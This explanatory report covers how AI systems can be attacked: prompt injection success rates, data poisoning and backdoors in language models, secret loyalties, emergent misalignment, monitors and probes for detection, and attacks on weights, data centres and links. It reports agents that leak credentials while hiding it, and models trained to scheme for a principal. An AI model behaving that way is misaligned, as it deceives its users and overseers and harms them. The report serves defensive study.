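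Sometimes the only result is a wrong answer. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) mentions researchers who hid instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable verdict. The damage can be greater if the model is an agent with tools to send messages, run code or change files.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks only for an inbox summary, but the assistant forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them.

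The individual actions need not look dangerous. An administrator might list the files in a folder, encrypt them or delete the originals as part of routine work. Kurakin and colleagues point out that the three steps together amount to a ransomware attack.

Intelligence agencies are vulnerable to this kind of deception because much of what they analyse comes from the people they are watching. An adversary that suspects a language model will process its intercepted messages could write some of them to deceive the model.

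### How often injections succeed

Published attack success rates for 2026 range from zero to more than 95%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how many attempts the testers allowed and whether the attacker could learn from failures.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian and colleagues, describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it. Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

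An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, success by the 200th would have been practically certain.

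Attackers who adapt their injections succeed far more often than those who reuse old ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise the injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar gap. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the public competition succeed against recent Gemini models. But when the researchers had a group of cooperating AI agents search for new injections against Gemini 4 Argon, the agents succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

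The table gives the share of scenarios or tasks in which at least one attack succeeded. The Gemini and Claude Fable results are for models without added safeguards against injection.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fixed attacks from competitions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1% |
| Anthropic, web browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 9% (10 of 110) |
| Anthropic, graphical interface | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 14% (2 of 14) |
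| Anthropic, coding, stronger attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 95% (38 of 40) |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | 31% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 64 | 65% |

The figure for coding was high because a safeguard against misuse made the product easier to hijack. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possible hacking, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in that test came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. Operators therefore need test results for the whole system they will use, since results for its best model alone can be misleading.

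A good score may also mean that the attacker was weak. The security company Gray Swan built the automated attackers for Anthropic's coding tests. Its earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. In the Google DeepMind tests, Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack by three weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts, but it lost in 13% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of itself.

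Real attackers may be less successful than this. Anthropic notes that they normally do not know the details of the system they target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Kurakin and colleagues also chose harmless goals for their injections, such as getting an assistant that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure. These goals test whether a model will follow injected instructions at all, but a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to do damage.

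These tests used civilian tasks such as coding and browsing, so they don't show how often an attack on a military system would succeed. The Pentagon's reliance on commercial models weakens one of the protections that Anthropic describes, because a rival could practise on the public version of a model, though not on the military software around it. RAND's experiment with substitute models suggests that some of what the rival learned would carry over to the military system.

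*BrowseSafe++* found that wrong answers were easier to cause than wrong actions. Attacks that only had to corrupt the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, while attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. The lower success rate for actions is some comfort to people who let agents act for them, but less to users of a decision-support system, because a corrupted answer may be all an enemy needs if a commander acts on it.

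### Defences

Training models to resist injections seems to help. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts by the strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios, while the older Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in only 3%. General ability does not fully explain such differences. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, do well on standard benchmarks but withstood the attacks in 5% of scenarios or fewer. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

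But attackers improve too, and the same advance that makes a model harder to deceive can also make it better at deceiving others. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced the weakest Gemini attacker with the strongest, average resistance across the seven models they tested fell from 42% to 23%.

Developers can also filter what reaches the model. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, inspect the output of an agent's tools before the model acts on it. In the harder coding test, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. The attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes made the attacker try more often, which is much more useful if someone is watching for repeated failures.

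Filters and training have both looked better in early tests than they turned out to be. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. These defences had kept attack success rates close to zero, but attackers who adapted to each one raised the rate to more than 90%. Google DeepMind ran a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with outside defences switched on. The attacker, a freely downloadable model given only 25 attempts per scenario, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios.

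Limits on an agent's permissions do not depend on anyone recognising the attack. If ordinary software outside the model prevents an assistant from sending messages, a hidden instruction to forward the inbox will fail, however persuasive. Anthropic warns that any agent able both to read private data and to act for the user is vulnerable. Removing either ability therefore prevents that kind of theft, but it also makes the agent less useful.

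Anthropic's "auto mode" is a compromise that combines the probes with a second filter that blocks potentially dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in ten attempts at each of 110 browsing scenarios. This is encouraging, but the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, so the result does not show how well auto mode would withstand attacks adapted to it. Permissions also do little to prevent false answers, because a system can give one without taking any forbidden action.

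For cameras and radar, the nearest equivalent is to compare independent sources. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different sensors and running several models on the same picture at different scales, because a pattern that works at one scale is very unlikely to work at all of them. If the results disagree, a person can check the picture. The other defences they tried had greater drawbacks. Blue could split its training data among three models and keep two in reserve in case Red stole the first, but each model was then weaker, with an accuracy under attack of between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before the model processed them made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's normal accuracy by 20%.

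Comparing readings from different sensors helps only if the same trick does not fool them all. The disguises that *PLA Daily* recommends are meant to fool several kinds of sensor at once. Comparing readings also creates work for the human reviewers. In RAND's scenario, Red could use decoys to generate so many false detections that Blue would eventually have to ignore its AI system.

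## Corrupting a model before it is used

An attacker who corrupts a model itself can affect every copy of it, perhaps for years, whereas prompt injections and adversarial patterns affect only the inputs that contain them. Attackers can do this because developers cannot read everything they train on. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection taken mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers use much smaller and mostly private datasets to turn it into an assistant or an agent. An attacker can try to poison the data at either stage.

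### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides these attacks by purpose. *Sabotage* makes a model less capable, for instance less intelligent or slower to run, while *subversion* makes it serve the attacker's interests. Developers will probably notice sabotage, because the model's scores on standard tests will drop. They may miss subversion, because a subverted model can do excellent work except on the few occasions that matter to the attacker.

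The crudest form of subversion is political bias, such as consistent sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. This could influence a great many people, but the model shows the bias all the time, so testers can find it by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find. For example, a drone with a backdoor might work normally in every trial and then fail to engage any vehicle that carries a certain marking. The most sophisticated form is a *secret loyalty*, an implanted, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one party, the model's principal, across many situations. The attacker specifies a backdoor's behaviour in advance, whereas a model with a fully developed secret loyalty would work out for itself how to help its principal.

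The method depends largely on the attacker's access. Anyone can put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining. Poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider. Major Conti thinks this method would work best against Chinese and Russian models. An insider can also study the developer's filters and design poisoned data to pass them. Someone with enough access could replace the finished weights with a corrupted set.

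Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers, since they have the money, skill and motive. They rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely, and they expect little interest from criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or theft. They also list misaligned AI agents, which might one day tamper with the training of their successors.

### From a web page to the training data

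Most text on the web never reaches a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of an attacker's text would get through if posted in public comment sections. The study found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training collections. The researchers then inserted test comments into saved copies of such pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of the kept comments passed the filters for language and quality.

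Multiplying the three figures (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives a chance of about 0.13% that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data. To get 250 poisoned documents into that data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. A network of automated accounts could do this, though it is too many for one person to do by hand.

Graf and colleagues never posted on live websites, so their estimate leaves out the effect of moderators and spam protection. They also used the filters from only one open collection, and commercial developers may filter differently. The route matters a great deal. The archive does not save text in online advertisements, so text placed there would not have reached the collection.

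Banerjee and Aarne report one case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories from which the Chinese company DeepSeek drew training data for its R1 model. They say this let users bypass the model's safeguards, which would mean that one person with no access to the company poisoned a leading model. But their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and people often bypass the safeguards of models that nobody has poisoned. To establish the cause, DeepSeek would have to train R1 again without the planted text.

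### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which made large models seem safer because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data to implant a simple behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger and writes normally otherwise.

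The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text for each weight, so a fixed number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of the text for larger models. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

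| | Model with 600 million weights | Model with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

The same 250 documents were enough for the larger model. If success had depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, the attacker would have needed almost 22 times as many. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. A bigger training set also gives an attacker more places to plant the documents.

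The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues gave a model with 8 billion weights a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

These results are for particular models and behaviours and may not hold for others. A model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards, and making a model produce gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker. Still, a decision-support system that produced gibberish at a time the enemy chose could do real harm.

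Sabotage seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share of its data grows:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

- *ε* is the share of the training data that is poisoned.
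- *P* is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, here for a poisoned model and a clean one trained in the same way.
- *Δ* is the damage, as a proportional increase in perplexity.
- *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results, which vary with the model's size and the length of its training.

Doubling the poisoned share would double the damage if *a* were 1 and quadruple it if *a* were 2. The simplest theory predicts 2, because the poison moves the model away from its best settings by a distance proportional to *ε*, and near those settings the loss rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because some rare examples carry an unusual amount of information, which smooth theories of training leave out.

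General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned, so an attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything has to produce more poisoned data as the training set grows. The damage will also show up in tests. A backdoor needs far less poisoned data and is harder to notice.

### More harmful behaviour

Researchers have since implanted behaviour more dangerous than gibberish. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to leak their user's credentials in response to a chosen trigger. The agents still carried out the requested task and did not mention the leak in their replies. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from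 about 1,000. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent often leaked credentials without the trigger as well, which would expose the attack.

The attacker in that experiment trains and publishes the model, so they can easily use a thousand examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker with a harder task, who can only add documents to the web text used for pretraining, while the developer does all the post-training with clean data. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents that operate a computer.

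When the trigger was present, the largest agent ran the attacker's command in 92.7% of the test tasks, the middle one in 51.9%, and the smallest in 13.1%. These figures somewhat overstate how reliably the attack works, because the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted the task if the attack succeeded once. Standard tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on these tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

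The trigger in these tests occurs naturally on the target's machines. When the attacker had to plant the trigger in material the agent would read, the largest agent ran the command in only 10.5% of tasks.

A poisoned share of 0.1% is also a lot of text, about 500,000 documents in this collection. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents, success with the planted trigger fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, though this was a single series of runs. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that reliably taught much larger models to produce gibberish. Harmful actions therefore seem to need more poison, at least in small models, and 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough for every backdoor. Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier-size model, but success rose as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights, which is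 a reason to worry about what such a test would find.

### Whether backdoors survive, and who can find them

Clean post-training may not erase a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, an influential paper from January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into language models and then put the models through safety training. The backdoors could survive it, and were more likely to do so in larger models. Adversarial training, meant to remove the bad behaviour, sometimes hid it instead. But the researchers had full control of the models when they implanted the backdoors, so their results did not show that an outsider could implant such backdoors.

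Hu and colleagues have shown this on a small scale. They planted a backdoor using only pretraining text, yet the largest agent they tested was as vulnerable at the end of post-training as it was after the first stage of post-training.

Other results are more encouraging. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on clean data substantially weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents. But reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, could then preserve what was left of the backdoors, and in some settings it made the attack more successful.

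Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned training text could make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their largest model, at 1.3 billion weights, selected the attacker's chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the rate fell to 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. Less than 15% of the poisoning's effect remained in the largest model, compared with about 40% in the smallest.

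Larger models retained Hu's backdoors better but lost Graf's biases faster. This may be because a bias affects ordinary answers, which post-training can correct, while a backdoor stays dormant during clean training, leaving little to correct. If so, post-training protects best against subversion that shows up in ordinary answers, which is also the easiest kind to find.

Detection has improved since *Sleeper Agents*. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could detect that type of backdoor. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cautions that probes may not work on a model trained to defeat them.

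Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of catching their credential-leaking agents, and three worked. The most practical was a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It caught every leak and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. But all the leaks used the same command, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch a variety of attacks. The other two methods that worked were making the model's output unusually random and comparing its weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. The fourth method, running safety benchmarks, did not distinguish the poisoned agents from clean ones.

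The owner can use this kind of monitor without knowing the trigger or seeing inside the model. Like limits on an agent's permissions, however, it would do little to stop a decision-support system from giving bad advice.

### Emergent misalignment

An attacker may not need training examples of the bad behaviour they want to cause. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure computer code. The examples contained nothing about values, but the models endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour produces many other kinds of misbehaviour.

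This alone would be of limited use to an adversary, since a model that endorses violence in casual conversation is unlikely to pass its developer's tests. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed that the misbehaviour can be tied to a trigger. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on a mixture of clean examples, introduced by a normal instruction, and examples of an assistant cheating on its tasks, introduced by a trigger instruction. When the cheating examples made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time if the trigger instruction was present. Under the normal instruction, it behaved much like the original model.

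Without the clean examples, the rate was 6.7%, about the same as for the untrained model. Adding clean data had strengthened the backdoor, the opposite of what one would expect. The effect was much larger in a harmless test in which the trait was answering in German. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but adding 100,000 clean examples led the model to answer in German on 72.0% of the prompts that contained the trigger.

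Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which in simplified form is:

$$\text{trait} = a \cdot \text{task} + b \cdot \text{trigger}$$

Here *task* is 1 if the prompt belongs to the kind of task used in training and 0 otherwise. *Trigger* is 1 when the trigger is present, and *trait* is 1 when the model shows the implanted behaviour. All three are 1 in the poisoned examples, which establish only that *a* + *b* = 1. A model trained on these alone tends to link the trait to the task, so the trait does not appear when someone asks about something else. Adding clean examples, which have the task but not the trigger or the trait, gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The model then shows the trait whenever the trigger appears, whatever the question.

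An attacker could therefore cause some broad misbehaviour without specifying a full goal, since the training examples contained cheating but no visible examples of the wider misalignment that followed. The attacker would have little control over the result, though. A rate of 15.7% is low, and the misbehaviour does not serve anyone's particular interests. That might be enough for a state that only wanted a rival's system to become unreliable during a crisis, but making the system overlook that state's submarines would require a more precise attack.

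### Secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger built the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held suitable extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, at all three sizes. When a different politician stood to gain, it appeared in at most 1%. The loyalty was harder to implant than a plain backdoor, which worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. Audits limited to questioning the finished model mostly failed to detect it.

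This shows that someone with access to post-training can make a model favour a named person in narrow circumstances. A model that schemes for a foreign government, choosing its own opportunities and methods while hiding its purpose, would go much further, and no public experiment has produced one. The online post *how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* makes the same distinction between subtly favouring someone and reasoning strategically on that person's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the ability to scheme in this way, though they expect this to change soon. They also doubt whether poisoned web text could instil such precise behaviour.

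*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers should prioritise the problem of secret loyalties now. It concludes that the defence has to be technical, because customers and regulators can object only to a loyalty they know about. Working examples of secretly loyal models already exist, and one deployed model has behaved a little like them. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weak evidence of a threat from attackers, because xAI described the behaviour as unintended and users noticed it.

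Secret loyalties are also arguably easier to counter than misalignment, because a person has to implant them and they have to benefit someone. Testers can list the parties a model might plausibly be loyal to, such as rival governments and the heads of AI companies, and check how it treats each of them, but they can't list every wrong objective that training might produce by accident. Defenders can also carry out the likely attack themselves and study the traces it leaves. If they catch the culprit, the next training run should be safer, whereas accidental misalignment may return. An agency can also have models from several companies check one another's work, as Banerjee and Aarne also suggest, because an attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all.

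This argument is most convincing for a single insider at a single company. A foreign intelligence service can replace an agent who gets caught, and poisoned data in a shared web archive could reach several developers at once. A threat can also be easier to counter than misalignment and still be very hard to counter. The ICML paper describes the existence of a specific principal as an advantage for defenders, so the two sides are closer than they first appear and differ mainly in how much time they think there is.

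### Screening and tracing the data

The obvious defence is to filter out poisoned documents before training. Banerjee and Aarne use the findings of Souly and colleagues to argue that a filter would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose that it removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. To get 250 through, the attacker must submit 250,000, or about 420 million tokens at the average length that Souly and colleagues report. In a training collection of 100 trillion tokens, that would still be only 0.00042% of the text. (Banerjee and Aarne assume shorter documents and get 0.00029%.)

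The experiments suggest that the tiny percentage, which makes the filter look almost useless, is the wrong measure. The filter has multiplied the attacker's work by a thousand. If only 0.13% of attempted comments reach the collection to begin with, the attacker would have to try about 190 million pages instead of 190,000. A good filter would therefore seriously hinder an outsider, but it is hard to build one that recognises the poison without discarding large amounts of useful text.

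How well a filter works depends on whether the poisoned examples look harmful. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate samples of their training data for signs of a problem. The poisoned examples openly showed the harmful behaviour, and the model picked them out even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. In the German experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers that contained no German words, and a reader checking them one by one would have found nothing wrong. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could also find nothing, because the effect appeared only when the batch was mixed with other data.

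Developers can also track the provenance of their data, meaning where each piece came from and who has changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source and date of every item, logging every change and storing the data where no employee can edit it alone. Developers could occasionally plant known bad samples to check that nobody has weakened the filters. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments separately from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post.

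Good records would help against insiders, who would have to leave a trace of what they added, and would help investigators find the cause of a problem afterwards. They would not reveal that a web page is dishonest, since a poisoned page has a genuine address like any other. Because no developer can be sure that its data are clean, Hu and colleagues regard limits on the deployed agent as the more practical defence. These limits resemble the permissions that protect against prompt injection, and include isolating the agent from other systems and requiring a person to approve risky actions.

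Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) treats tamper-proof tracking of all training data as the best long-term protection against secret loyalties. The research note predicts that poisoning could become catastrophic only once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. But companies may have to start building the tracking systems well before then. The note also says that, as of January 2026, leading companies probably could not reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with a different one. If that is still true, an attacker with the right access to a company's computers would not need to poison any data.

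## Attacking the computers, links and projects behind an AI system

Developers store a trained model as a file of weights. The file does nothing until computers load it, those computers receive electricity and data, and someone or something acts on the output. An attacker can interfere at any of these points. In an essay on AI integrity, Banerjee sorts the damage into the three categories security engineers usually use. Stealing the weights breaches confidentiality, secretly altering them breaches integrity, and cutting off the power breaches availability. An attack on integrity is more likely to lead to a loss of control because it leaves the system running, while an attack on availability usually stops it.

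### Weights and updates

An intruder who can edit the weights could damage the model by setting some of them to zero or adding random noise. Banerjee rates this a fairly minor threat because the damage is easy to find. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record the loss for each, so a sudden jump in loss stands out, though companies in a hurry may not check for one. Developers who find the damage can presumably go back to the last good copy.

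Swapping the whole file for a corrupted model trained elsewhere is more dangerous. Screening the training data does not prevent this, because the developer's own training went as planned. Banerjee suggests computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and regularly checking the running model against it. A cryptographically signed record of how the developer trained the model would protect the hash. Like Alice's secret key, the signature works because Eve cannot sign the file she swaps in.

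Software updates give an attacker a similar opportunity, since they replace files on many machines at once. A valid signature shows that an update came from the developer, so if someone corrupted the model before the developer signed it, every machine would accept the corrupted version.

### Cutting the links

For *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) asked experts how an adversary would attack military AI. They thought the most likely methods were blinding sensors, flooding the system with confusing data, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Attackers could also disable satellites, sabotage a data centre's water cooling or interfere with the screens people use to control autonomous systems.

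If an enemy cuts the cable between a headquarters and its decision-support system, the staff lose the system's advice, but no machine is acting against their wishes. The result of jamming the link to an armed drone depends on what its makers programmed it to do when the link fails. Its owners lose the use of it for a while if it lands or flies home, but if it continues under its own software, it may go on choosing where to fly and what to attack when nobody can recall it.

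Jamming is pushing armed forces towards the second design. Kunertova describes drones that navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. She expects wider use of fully autonomous drones, which also recognise and strike targets. Such drones are much harder to stop by jamming, but an enemy can still jam the link so that the owners cannot call them off. If the enemy has also deceived a drone about its target, the owners cannot correct the error or abort the attack. Greater autonomy therefore helps drones keep working under attack, but also makes it easier for an enemy to cause a loss of control.

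### Stuxnet and false displays

An attacker can also leave the link intact and falsify the information that operators receive, so that everything looks normal and they have no reason to shut anything down. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by subtly changing how they ran, and Banerjee notes that it reported normal readings to the operators while doing so.

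Stuxnet attacked conventional industrial equipment, so it doesn't show how easily someone could corrupt a trained model. But its combination of altered behaviour and false reports would be dangerous in an AI system with the power to act. A false display can keep operators from using a stop button that still works, whereas a blank screen would at least prompt them to use their emergency procedures.

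AI agents may also be harder to check than centrifuges. An engineer can check whether a centrifuge is spinning at the correct speed with a separate instrument, but an agent that handles thousands of different tasks has no single correct reading. Its operators may also depend on logs stored on the computers the attacker has entered. Separate logs that neither the agent nor its servers can edit would help, as would a manual power switch. Kunertova recommends that NATO maintain and rehearse secondary systems for passing information. These would also give operators something to compare with the main display.

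### Data centres in the 2026 Iran war

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. AWS confirmed both hits and said that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that the disruption at first seemed local and limited.

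Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that further disruption in April took all of AWS's Bahrain operations offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some with the help of backups.

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones no more than 100 kilometres apart. If one zone fails, the others can take over its work. This protects against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect several zones at once, but an enemy can choose to attack them all. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its design could withstand.

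Iranian computing centres came under attack too. In an open letter, the president of Tehran's Sharif University of Technology (2026) wrote that a US-Israeli airstrike on 6 April had destroyed the university's computing centre, including servers and research data built up over decades. *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), an Associated Press report in Arab Times, quotes a professor there who said that all the university's web services were down. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) adds that the data centre supported Iran's national AI platform. The strike may be the closest known case to a military strike on a rival's AI project. But Israel said it was attacking alleged military infrastructure at universities, and none of these accounts gives AI as the reason for the strike.

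The evidence for other strikes is weaker. NDTV lists several that rest on press reports or Iranian claims, and w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports a later claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Three AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Iran | AWS confirmed the damage |
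| 11 March | Bank Sepah data centre, Tehran | Apparently the US or Israel | Press report cited by NDTV |
| 1 April | AWS site, Bahrain | Iran | Press report cited by NDTV |
| 2 April | Oracle data centre, Dubai | Iran | Iranian state media only |
| 6 April | Sharif University computing centre, Tehran | The US and Israel | The university's president and a professor |
| July | AWS site, Bahrain | Iran | Revolutionary Guards' claim, which AWS's status page did not confirm |

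Iran had a military reason to be interested in AWS, which hosts Maven and runs Claude for some American intelligence work. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an Iranian news agency's claim that the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the role of data centres in supporting enemy forces. RUSI thinks Iran very probably meant to hit the UAE sites, but doubts that Iran knew whether they held any military work. Cloud customers can also move their work to another region.

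The strikes are good evidence that states will bomb data centres. It is hard to tell from them whether bombing a data centre disables an enemy's AI, because nobody has said publicly whether they disrupted any American military computing. The known effects were outages in services such as banking, payments and delivery apps. Attackers may not even need to hit the servers, since one analyst whom Kahn cites points out that destroying some of the cooling units can take a data centre offline.

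### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

This vulnerability is central to the theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). The paper considers a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state keeps control of the AI, it could gain weapons that leave every rival defenceless, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The paper argues that rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project whichever outcome they expect, and that a state that understands this should not openly bid for dominance.

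"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation after an attack, MAIM depends on the threat to attack first and stop a project before it succeeds.

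Hendrycks and colleagues set out an example of how the attacks might escalate:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, quietly degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or disable data centres and power plants.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
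5. Wider hostilities, including large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

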